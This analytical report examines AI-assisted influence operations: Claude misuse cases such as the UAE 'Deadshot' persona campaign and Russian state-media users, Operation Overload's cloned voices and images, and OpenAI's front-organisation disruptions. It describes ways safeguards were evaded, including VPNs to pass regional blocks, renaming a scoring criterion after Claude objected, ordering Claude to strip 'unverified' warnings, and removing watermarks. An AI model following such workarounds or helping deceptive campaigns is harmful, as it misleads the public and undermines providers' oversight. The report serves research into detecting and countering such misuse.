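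The users hid their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. Some documents also had official branding in the footer. Hiding their locations got them past the regional block but did little to stop Anthropic from identifying them.

The operator behind the UAE campaign was more systematic, giving Claude a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform and a file of instructions for dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The file came with each session, so the operator never had to explain the mission again. Claude helped with about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation that copied a real Swiss group's identity, and profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament. It also helped compile files on UN human rights experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

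The operator also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses, without mentioning the UAE. Anthropic contradicts itself about whether the testimony was delivered. In its list of trends, the company describes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session, but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. If the witnesses did speak, this would be one of the more consequential uses of Claude among the nine cases, because diplomats would have heard a government's arguments as independent evidence.

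The ratings for these two cases look high. Anthropic put the UAE campaign in Category Three because it ran on several platforms, but the Iranian opposition network in Category Two did too. For the Iranian state offices, Anthropic cited posts on channels sympathetic to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Catapult had paid to promote its content on more than 100 Iranian channels, some tied to the Guards. Nimmo's Category Three requires a message to spread to new communities, and a paid post on a friendly channel is weak evidence of that.

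In the Central African Republic, the operator had a real audience from the start. Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group set up in 2017, broadcast pro-Russian and anti-French material every day. The operator also got some of this material onto the national broadcaster by giving places on a Russian training programme in exchange for airtime. Claude turned the operator's talking points into scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist.

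The operator also used Claude to manage the station's staff. Claude wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operator's side scored the articles, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political part of the scoring, the operator gave it a neutral name and continued. The operator also used original design files to forge letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry.

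The station kept its staff and listeners after Anthropic's ban. The operator had done most of the planning before using Claude, and Politology, the Russian organisation behind the work, was also paying for ChatGPT. The broadcasts didn't depend on Claude, though the ban may have made scripts harder to write for a while.

The Russian state-media users published through even larger outlets. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, another state agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated them, which made it look as though several newsrooms had confirmed a single claim. Before the September 2025 parliamentary election, the same person spread invented allegations about Moldova's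 president, Maia Sandu.

A contractor wrote articles for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet produced captions and voiceover scripts for live television. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as fact.

Some of this was open propaganda, such as captions on Russian state television, where the source is plain to viewers. The Telegram channel and the chain of outlets fit the definition of an influence operation better. There is also little evidence of how many people the material reached, even though its publishers are well known. Anthropic matched one Telegram post with about 2,000 views, a post by Sputnik Africa and at least one broadcast item, but couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output had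 involved Claude.

### Claude in smaller operations

LKM, the French agency behind 70 fake news sites, gave each site a matching X account and used more than 250 other accounts to comment on and spread the articles. It required Claude to return each article in a fixed format that software could publish, with several internal links to raise the site's search ranking. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Articles by local writers would have taken longer to produce but would have been harder to spot as part of a single operation.

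Anthropic thinks one or more of LKM's customers may have had an interest in that conflict. It cites a "heavy focus" on Congo, but only 318 of at least 8,913 articles, less than 4%, were about Congo. The X accounts are better evidence, because in the network's first weeks most of its fake followers had ties to Congo and its Congolese news page was the most popular.

The Malaysian platform ran about 1,000 X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The company also ran a fake outlet, Malaysia Pulse, which took stories from Russian and Chinese state media and removed the original publisher's name. The company tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded.

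The Kenyan case was much simpler. One person repeatedly asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets that sounded like spontaneous opinions. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The person used the same instructions to advertise shops. Often the user had already drafted the tweets and only wanted Claude to make them sound more human.

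This case also contains a rare sign of displacement. OpenAI had told Anthropic about an operator who was back on its platform after earlier enforcement. That tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan account, and this was the only one of the nine cases that began with a tip from another AI developer. The operator seems to have used both companies' models, though Anthropic doesn't say which came first. A ban by either company alone would probably have achieved little.

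The Bangladeshi operator automated more of his work than the Kenyan did. Each time his script ran, Claude produced 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. He made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in about 100 batches. The material supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and he aimed it at rural supporters who read little. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no sign that the party directed or paid him.

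The Iranian opposition network tried to influence individuals as well as large audiences. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled movement. At least four of those involved worked for media outlets belonging to the movement's political wing. They shared a Claude-based agent, "Viktor", that kept lists of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. New users could follow the movement's approach without writing their own instructions.

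To impersonate the Iranian activist, the agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and copied his style. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They grouped people by city, job, politics and arrest history. Banning the accounts doesn't delete any copies of the profiles that the operators have saved elsewhere.

Controls aimed at saved instructions have a similar weakness. An operator can copy a doctrine file or a persona record into another company's model, which makes switching easier. The same files help investigators, because wording that recurs across hundreds of sessions is easy to recognise.

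### How Anthropic judges uplift

Anthropic judges uplift, the extra harm someone does with AI, by how much faster an actor works, how much more they can do at once, and how much deeper the work goes. These measures come from its chapter on hacking, where Anthropic can sometimes time an attack or count the victims. For example, one group went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

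The influence cases can also be described in terms of speed, scale and depth. Claude gave the Kenyan marketer speed. At Musser's assumed rate of 5 to 25 posts an hour, writing 50 tweets by hand would take 2 to 10 hours, or less if the marketer had already drafted them. LKM gained scale, running 70 sites in about 20 languages. The Iranian opposition network gained depth, since one person would need about 144 hours to read 52,000 messages at ten seconds each, even without writing any profiles.

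But these figures measure the work done, while Anthropic's definition concerns harm. Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no real engagement. The cases with the widest reach used radio, television and established news outlets whose audiences didn't depend on Claude.

Anthropic doesn't use the word "uplift" in its influence chapter, and none of the nine cases includes a measured comparison with work done without AI. Instead, the company estimates the staff needed, saying that the Russian state-media users produced what would normally take a whole team of editors and that the Iranian documents would otherwise have needed a "fully staffed program office". These estimates are plausible, but the Iranian users already worked for state institutions, and Catapult had dozens of activists. Claude may have replaced some of their work or produced plans that nobody would otherwise have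 bothered to write.

The surveillance chapter comes closest to comparing work before and after AI. Anthropic says that a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't give the unit's earlier staff numbers or output. Its case study of a Chinese religious affairs operation describes one operator doing a team's work, but doesn't mention an earlier, larger unit. Better tools, budget cuts or a reorganisation could also explain a smaller staff.

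Researchers could properly test some influence cases. Sputnik Moldova was publishing before its former editor used Claude, so they could count articles before and after the account's first use, as Wack and colleagues did for DCWeekly. Anthropic would need to provide that date and identify which articles Claude helped write. LKM would be harder to test this way because its sites seem to have used AI from the beginning.

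Anthropic doesn't report how long the Bangladeshi operator's work took or how much time he lost to bans, so any estimate of how much the bans slowed him is rough. If inventing a batch by hand took three hours, his 100 batches would have taken 300 hours, and the 56 hours he might have spent replacing banned accounts would have used up less than a fifth of the time Claude saved. If a batch took only 30 minutes, replacing the accounts would have taken more time than Claude saved.

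### Why none of the operators used Fable or Mythos

All nine operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos models. This seems to suggest that influence operators don't need the most capable AI, though there are other explanations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about surveillance, where the cases also involved only the three weaker families.

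The simplest explanation is timing. Most operators could never use Mythos, because Anthropic limited it to selected partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so operators could have used it for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and a government order made it unavailable for part of June. The Malaysian operators had registered their fake news site in May, and the UAE network was running a coordinated campaign on June 4. Operators like these would have had to switch models during their operations to appear in the report as Fable users.

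For most of the period, Opus models were the strongest that Anthropic offered to the general public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 wasn't far ahead on general tests, scoring four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An operation that used Opus was therefore using close to the best model available. Anthropic doesn't say which of the influence cases used Opus and which used the cheaper models. That information would be more informative than the absence of Fable.

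Price probably explains little for operators who wanted text. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to the trade publication VKTR, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this is double the price of Opus 4.8. If LKM had used Fable to read 1,000 words and write 1,000 words for each of its 8,913 articles, it would have spent about $710. Using Opus 4.8 would have saved it about $355, a minor sum for an advertising agency.

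A persona service would notice the difference more, because it calls the model for every decision. Suppose 100 accounts each decide whether to like 100 posts a day, and Claude reads 2,000 tokens of persona record and context each time. The reading alone would cost $200 a day with Fable 5 and $100 with Opus 4.8. Over a year, the operator would pay an extra $36,500 for Fable. Speed could matter too. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives both speed and price as reasons ordinary users often don't need Fable.

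Safeguards clearly led some people to use models other than Fable, but for work unrelated to influence operations. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. In biology, Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Fable's extra classifiers cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Fortune reports that Opus 4.8 answers most of the requests they block. Nothing in the nine influence cases suggests that an operator tried Fable and was blocked by its safeguards.

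Anthropic also keeps all data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to detect misuse that develops over many requests. A careful operator might avoid Fable for that reason, but the people who left their ministry's name in a document footer were not careful and probably didn't consider data retention.

The absence of Fable is therefore weak evidence about what operators need, since timing could explain most of it. The tasks are better evidence, because models released before 2026 could write 50 tweets, translate a news story and draft an employment contract. Anthropic found the persona service in early 2025, so a model at least a year older than Fable could already manage more than 100 accounts. If open-weight models follow a few months behind the best hosted ones, an operator in 2026 could build a similar service on one.

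Stronger models may matter more to operators who want AI to run a campaign with little human help, since Mythos 5.1 did clearly better than earlier models in Anthropic's simulated campaigns. None of the nine operators had done this. People still chose the targets and the message, and the Iranian opposition network had a committee to approve content.

Operators might need a strong model only while they build their software. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans caused too much trouble. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, which then ran it with a model on its own computers. The Malaysian election platform could work the same way, with Claude writing the code and a weaker model rewriting the news. If Anthropic bans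 such an operator after the software is finished, the operator loses help with repairs and new features but keeps a working system.

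## Cheap image, voice and video tools in Operation Overload and similar campaigns

Anthropic and OpenAI look for influence operations on their services, but an operator who needs a fake photograph or voice can choose from many cheap tools with lighter controls. The people behind Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign active since 2023, have used such tools heavily. They put the logos of real news outlets such as the BBC and Euronews on invented stories and spread the stories on social media. Then they email journalists and ask them to fact-check the stories.

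Researchers also call Operation Overload "Matryoshka", after the Russian nesting dolls. Mosolova explains in *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* that the operators wrap each false claim in layers of reposts from old or hacked accounts.

### More fakes from free tools

CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, found 230 pieces of content from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024. They found 587 in the eight months to May 2025, according to Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 73. Videos increased roughly in step with the total, from 150 to 367, so the operators were also making more of other content, not shifting to video.

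The researchers judged that AI had helped make most of the newer material, and attributed the increase to free consumer tools. The timing fits, because Recorded Future (2024) still described the campaign's use of AI voices and images as "exploratory" that October. But the campaign also sent more emails. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) put the number at about 71,000 between January and September 2024, and the 2025 study estimated up to 170,000 since then. The operators hadn't used AI to write the emails, so the campaign was probably also growing for other reasons, such as more staff or money.

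The researchers could identify only one of the image and voice tools. They ran some of the campaign's pictures, which supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, through SightEngine, a program that estimates which generator made an image. It gave a 99% likelihood that the pictures came from Flux, a generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers then gave Flux prompts that included hostile descriptions of Muslims and got pictures in much the same style, but this only shows that Flux could have made the originals. SightEngine's result is better evidence that it did, though 99% is the program's own confidence and not a measured error rate for this kind of picture.

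Black Forest Labs replied that it has several layers of safeguards, including metadata (information stored in the file) that lets platforms recognise an image as AI-generated. Aleksandra Atanasova, who led the research at Reset Tech, said the images her team reviewed contained no metadata. The operators may not have removed it deliberately, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The company's statement didn't mention banning anyone, but it may have had no accounts to ban because it has released some versions of Flux as open-weight models.

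The operators also cloned voices, using software that learns a voice from a recording and then speaks new text in it. In February 2025 they took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, discussing a social science prize. They replaced the sound with a copy of her voice urging Germans to riot and vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Alan Read, a theatre professor at King's College London, later found a fake video in which he appeared to compare the European Union to the Titanic. NewsGuard thought the same network was probably responsible.

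For a while, the operators seemed to lose interest in impersonating individuals. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the London research group ISD, found that the share of the campaign's X posts that did this fell by 30 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025, to 7%, while 70% impersonated news organisations. ISD thought the operators were simplifying their work to produce it faster.

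Cloned voices had returned by autumn 2026. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 videos in which Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker and other American celebrities seemed to tell people not to vote for Democrats. The operators had used real footage, altered the audio and added CNN's logo. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said Russia was running an online campaign against candidates for Congress.

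Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, reports that the German research centre CeMAS documented 141 of the campaign's videos about that year's state and local elections in Germany between June 30 and August 28. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians from five parties, not including the AfD, of murder, corruption, addiction and other failings. The total works out to about 70 videos a month on one country's elections, compared with an average of 46 a month on all subjects in the 2025 study. The two teams collected videos differently, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the operators ran short of tools.

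### Nine campaigns and a lot of slop

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for Graphika, reviewed nine campaigns to see what AI had done for influence operations more generally. Four were linked to Russia: CopyCop, Overload, Operation Undercut, and Doppelgänger, which copies the websites of real newspapers. Four promoted China's interests: Spamouflage, Falsos Amigos, Shadow Play, and Sneer Review. The ninth was a set of YouTube channels on which fake celebrities praised India.

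Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had no access to the operators' prompts, so they relied on traces of AI use in the published material. Some were strong evidence, such as instructions to a model left inside CopyCop's articles. Others took more judgement, such as presenters' lips that didn't match their words in Spamouflage's videos, and voices in the pro-India videos that didn't sound like the real Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey.

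Graphika found the Falsos Amigos network in August 2025 and judged that its operators were very likely in China. They ran 11 websites and 16 matching social media accounts, which republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and other languages without naming the source. The code of one site contained an image address with part of a prompt for a "vibrant and sleek logo design", which suggested that the operators had used OpenAI's DALL-E. The evidence for AI-written text was weaker, consisting of flowery summaries full of emojis. The operators had also left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures, which revealed the source.

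Shadow Play, a much larger campaign, had at least 30 YouTube channels and more than 4,500 videos when the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed it in 2023. Most of the videos were about China overtaking the United States in technology and trade. An artificial voice read each script over stock footage. The channels had 120 million views, or about 27,000 per video, and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still considered the campaign a failure, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

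Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but that the quality stayed low and few real people engaged with the results. The finding about quality is partly circular, because outside researchers recognise AI content by its mistakes and would be less likely to include a campaign whose AI images looked perfect. Some of the faults Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite, such as poor grammar, might not come from AI. By 2025, a grammatical mistake was better evidence of a human writer than of a language model.

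The finding about scale doesn't hold everywhere either. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* used machine learning to identify covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, and found that the number of posts from these accounts halved between 2024 and 2026. Among the pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the number of languages used rose from two to six. The study excluded throwaway accounts that push a single story, so Overload's operators could have been flooding X at the same time. The two studies agree that engagement was low. A typical account in the Two Six data got one like, reply or share for every 3 to 50 posts.

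### Does low engagement mean failure?

One objection to Graphika's conclusion is that some AI-made content does find a large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with artificial presenters that mixed invented events into news about Ukraine. One channel falsely reported that a port had been destroyed. The people behind the channels may have wanted advertising money more than political influence, but the view counts suggest that cheaply made videos can still spread.

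View counts can also overstate a campaign's reach. In May 2025, 13 Overload accounts on TikTok got three million views before the platform limited them. ISD looked at more than 60 such accounts and found some with more likes than views, a sign that bots produced much of the activity.

Researchers also disagree about how much engagement CopyCop gets. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call the engagement with its posts minimal, while Recorded Future (2025) found that the network's targeted stories regularly get high engagement from real users. Both could be right, since the network's staged stories did much better than its AI-written filler.

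McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told Politico (2025) that one or a few viral videos a year would make all of Overload's other videos worthwhile. If she is right, and one video in 200 went viral by luck, a team making 100 a year would average one viral video every two years, and a team making 400 would average two a year. Cheap tools that let a team make more videos would then matter a great deal, even if the typical video had no audience.

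But the best-documented successes seem to depend on accounts with large followings rather than luck. Without such accounts, even 400 videos like the two that Storm-1516 operators posted in October 2026 would have achieved little. Both were fake and attacked a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 bots shared the post immediately, and that three accounts with large followings picked up one of the videos about 12 hours later. That video had roughly 857,000 views within a day.

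Others argue that engagement is the wrong measure, because volume can help operators in ways that likes and shares don't capture. Overload's best-supported effect of this kind on its targets is that it wastes fact-checkers' time. The news site Nordot reported that by mid-2024 the operators had contacted more than 800 organisations, and fact-checkers had published over 250 articles mentioning the campaign's claims. If each article took a day, that would be about a year's work for one person. The articles may also have helped the operators by publicising the claims.

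The emails probably took less time to deal with than their number suggests. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the 2025 study, mentions just over 700 recorded emails. If each had gone to all 240 or so known recipients, the total would be about 170,000, which looks like an upper limit. An organisation that received all 700 would need about two hours over eight months to delete them, at ten seconds each. The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN said the campaign made its members' work harder, but that they had largely recognised the false tips. Nobody seems to have measured how many other checks the members had to abandon.

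High volume may also satisfy the people who pay for a campaign. Chinese police operators reported how many thousands of posts they had made, and Trolling Stone's staff had a daily quota. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) quotes the claim that "our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens", which would suit a progress report. These examples suggest that operators count their output and boast, but they don't show that their superiors believe them or pay more for higher output. If their superiors do, a control that reduced output could cost operators money even when the public never saw the posts.

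The evidence about search results and chatbots is better, but it concerns other campaigns. The Clemson researchers who followed Storm-1516's rumours into Google searches also found that each new story about Zelenskyy made up about 7.5% of all discussion of him on X in the following week. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. The test used claims the network had already spread, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions about Russia. *Exposing Pravda* (Châtelet, 2025) traced the network's material into Wikipedia as well. These results suggest that text can have an effect without human readers. Overload's short videos with stolen logos are less likely to work this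 way, and there is no comparable evidence that they do.

### Rules, consent checks and watermarks

Several developers don't let their tools depict real people, particularly politicians. In the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians, and Meta's image generator rejected 590,000, according to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy. Many of these requests probably came from people making jokes. The companies didn't say how many came from influence operators, or what those operators did after being refused.

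OpenAI also barred its video generator Sora 2, released in autumn 2025, from showing public figures without their consent, but an operator could use another tool. Arman Tuganbaev, a Russian AI expert, told the BBC that "second-tier apps" trying to attract customers would make videos of specific people.

Many of the fakes didn't require a generator that would depict real people. In late December 2025, videos of young women calling for Poland to leave the EU went viral on TikTok. The women were artificial, so a rule against depicting real people would not have applied. Overload's celebrity videos used genuine footage and needed only a new voice. Storm-1516 typically hires actors and uses AI to replace their faces. A rule against depicting real people could block the face replacement, but only if the operators used a tool that enforced it.

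A voice-cloning service can check for consent, for example by asking the speaker to read out a sentence that changes each time and comparing it with the recording. Bourdon and Read didn't agree to have their voices copied, so the operators either used a tool without such a check or got past it. Nobody has identified the tool. OpenAI had a related check for people who wanted to appear in Sora videos, which was meant to confirm that a live person was in front of the camera. CybersecAsia reported that researchers got past it with public footage of chief executives and entertainers.

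Watermarks are meant to tell viewers where a video came from and can't stop anyone from making it. Sora 2 put a moving logo on its videos and recorded their origin in the file. The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reports that NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos based on five false claims from Russian campaigns and got all five, each in less than five minutes. A free online tool removed the logo in less than four minutes and left only a slight blur.

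Some people who spread fakes leave the generator's mark on them. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray* describes videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers who didn't want to fight, which spread on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. At least half still had a small Sora 2 logo, and in others the logo was partly hidden or covered with text, according to Scroll.media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*. Journalists could identify the generator from the logo, without the guesswork that Flux had required, but the logo didn't keep the videos off the platforms. Nobody knows who made the videos, so they may not have been part of an organised campaign.

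Social media companies could label or block marked videos automatically, but they don't do so reliably. A writer for Indicator, a publication about online deception, cropped the logo out of a Sora video of a fake fire and uploaded it to Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. None of them labelled it as AI-generated.

OpenAI told the BBC that it acts against accounts that engage in harmful deception, including by misrepresenting where content came from. But the documented removals for Overload came from social media platforms. In ISD's sample from the second quarter of 2025, X had removed 73% of the campaign's posts, up from 20% in the first quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. CheckFirst and Reset Tech had criticised X for doing very little, but most of their study covered the months before X's removal rate rose.

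Removing posts works whichever generator the operators used, but platforms have to do it quickly. In the October 2026 case, by late on the day after the Senate videos appeared, X had suspended the account that first posted them and one of the large accounts that spread them. One of the videos already had hundreds of thousands of views by then.

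## Front organisations and invented journalists

Overload's operators borrow the logos of real news outlets, while other operators invent institutions and journalists. This takes longer but gives editors, officials and job applicants somebody to deal with. OpenAI disclosed three operations of this kind in the second half of 2026. In August it reported on Russian operators who promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described "Dark Clark", an operation run from Russia that targeted Latin American countries, and "Bogus Bylines", an operation run from Iran that used invented journalists.

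### A research centre with real employees

The Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its head, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used her name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work.

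The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre and judged that the centre's staff had produced most of the original content. The company called the centre the "most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The method is older than ChatGPT. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the campaign with a 2020 operation in which Russians linked to the Internet Research Agency posed as an independent news outlet. It isn't clear how articles about Indian migrants were supposed to help a campaign that mostly attacked Ukraine. The operators may have wanted a respectable institution they could use later, and a dull subject would have given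 the staff little reason to be suspicious.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to translate and edit documents and to discuss staff pay and hiring decisions, according to 何 (2026), in *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體*, a Taiwanese summary of CyberScoop's coverage. Much of this would look normal in any small employer's chat history. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material with its models.

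A minority of the work was more obviously deceptive. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they could pass off as leaks, and to write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of these circulated online. The source mentions a fake recording that spread during protests in Bolivia and a TikTok video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine, but doesn't say how much of either came from ChatGPT.

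### Forged orders to schools

The operation's best-documented success began on May 21, 2026, when schools in Peru received emailed instructions that seemed to come from Lima's regional education authority. The schools were to hold 10- to 15-minute events about three Ukrainian political figures to mark a national day that the operators had invented, according to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian account based on other outlets' reporting.

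The instructions featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist who sought Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

The operators claimed in their reports that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian news outlet did report one such event. Stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

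The Polish story that NPR cites came out on July 2. BlackSeaNews reports that the forgery came to light only about two months after the email, when Ukraine's embassy enquired and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. So the Polish politician was probably reacting to a hoax that nobody had yet exposed.

BlackSeaNews also describes a forged order for schools in Ecuador to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. Some schools complied. The regional press reported a scandal, and the education minister condemned the ceremonies.

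OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. NPR attributes the rating to a political figure's public response. Officials also denied some of the operation's other false claims, and fact-checkers investigated them.

Denials and fact-checks are useful evidence because they come from people with no reason to exaggerate the operators' success. A ministry's denial at least shows that a claim had spread beyond the accounts that planted it. But a denial doesn't amplify a claim as the Polish politician did, and fact-checks alone would not justify a Five.

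One could even argue for a Six, because the forged orders led some schools to hold short ceremonies. But that is a much smaller consequence than Nimmo's own example of a Six, the resignation of a party chairwoman.

AI's contribution to this success was probably small. The hoax needed a convincing email address, knowledge of how Peru's schools receive instructions, and a subject that would anger people in Poland. ChatGPT could have improved the Spanish, but a fluent speaker could have written the email in an hour. The hoax worked because teachers trusted the ministry and because journalists found a real event to report.

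### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines wanted to get articles past editors, as Manuel Godsin's creators had in Africa. They invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to help write emails offering the articles to editors.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. That is an average of about six a month, or less than one per invented journalist, though publication became more frequent after the war began. The total includes syndicated articles, so the operators may have written fewer.

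The outlets differed in how closely they checked contributors. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the personas, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. The site has since taken down their author pages.

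OpenAI rated the articles Category Four because they reached the media. It based the rating more on publication than on known readership. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many of them saw or read a particular article.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category Two. Because the same people produced both the articles and the comments with the same model, better writing is unlikely to explain why the articles did better. Editors had given the articles an audience that the comments lacked.

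Even so, the articles are among the better evidence that a model can give operators something they would otherwise struggle to get. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it helped them write text that legitimate outlets would publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier.

The operators could have hired a human editor instead. If polishing each article took two hours, 100 articles would need about 200 hours over 16 months, or roughly 12 hours a month. Most governments or commercial clients could easily afford the wages. Secrecy may have been a bigger problem, since an editor might have asked why an American freelancer's English needed so much work. Using ChatGPT meant the operators didn't have to involve another person, although OpenAI could then see the drafts.

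Software for detecting AI-written text wouldn't have helped the outlets much. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI said that no reliable solution existed and that such programs often led to false accusations. Even a perfect detector would flag many honest contributors who use AI to improve their English.

Checking the writer's identity would have worked better. Hoskins claimed to be American, but X's public account details showed a connection through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram listed his account as being in Iran. An editor could have found either clue in a few minutes. Like the Iranian propagandists who used Claude, the operators had used VPNs to hide their location from the AI company, but they were less careful on X and Instagram.

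### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute described itself as an expert community in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three of the think tank's current and former experts, who had never heard of the institute. Two other listed experts had died before the institute was founded, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

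Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied, which gave the site competent research with almost no work. Some carried the wrong author's name. For example, the operators attributed a Migration Policy Institute article to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. The sampled articles were dated from September 2025 onwards, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published before October in archived copies of the website. The operators may have backdated some articles, or the archive may have missed them.

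The institute also produced its own "sovereignty index", which supposedly measured how independent countries were. OpenAI found that it portrayed Russia favourably, while the accompanying reports attacked countries that had criticised the invasion of Ukraine. The United States seems to have ranked first, though, since the institute wrote that Donald Trump had arrived in Beijing with the world's "No. 1 sovereignty index" and then given some of that autonomy away. This ranking could have made the index look less like Russian propaganda while still letting the institute criticise American policy.

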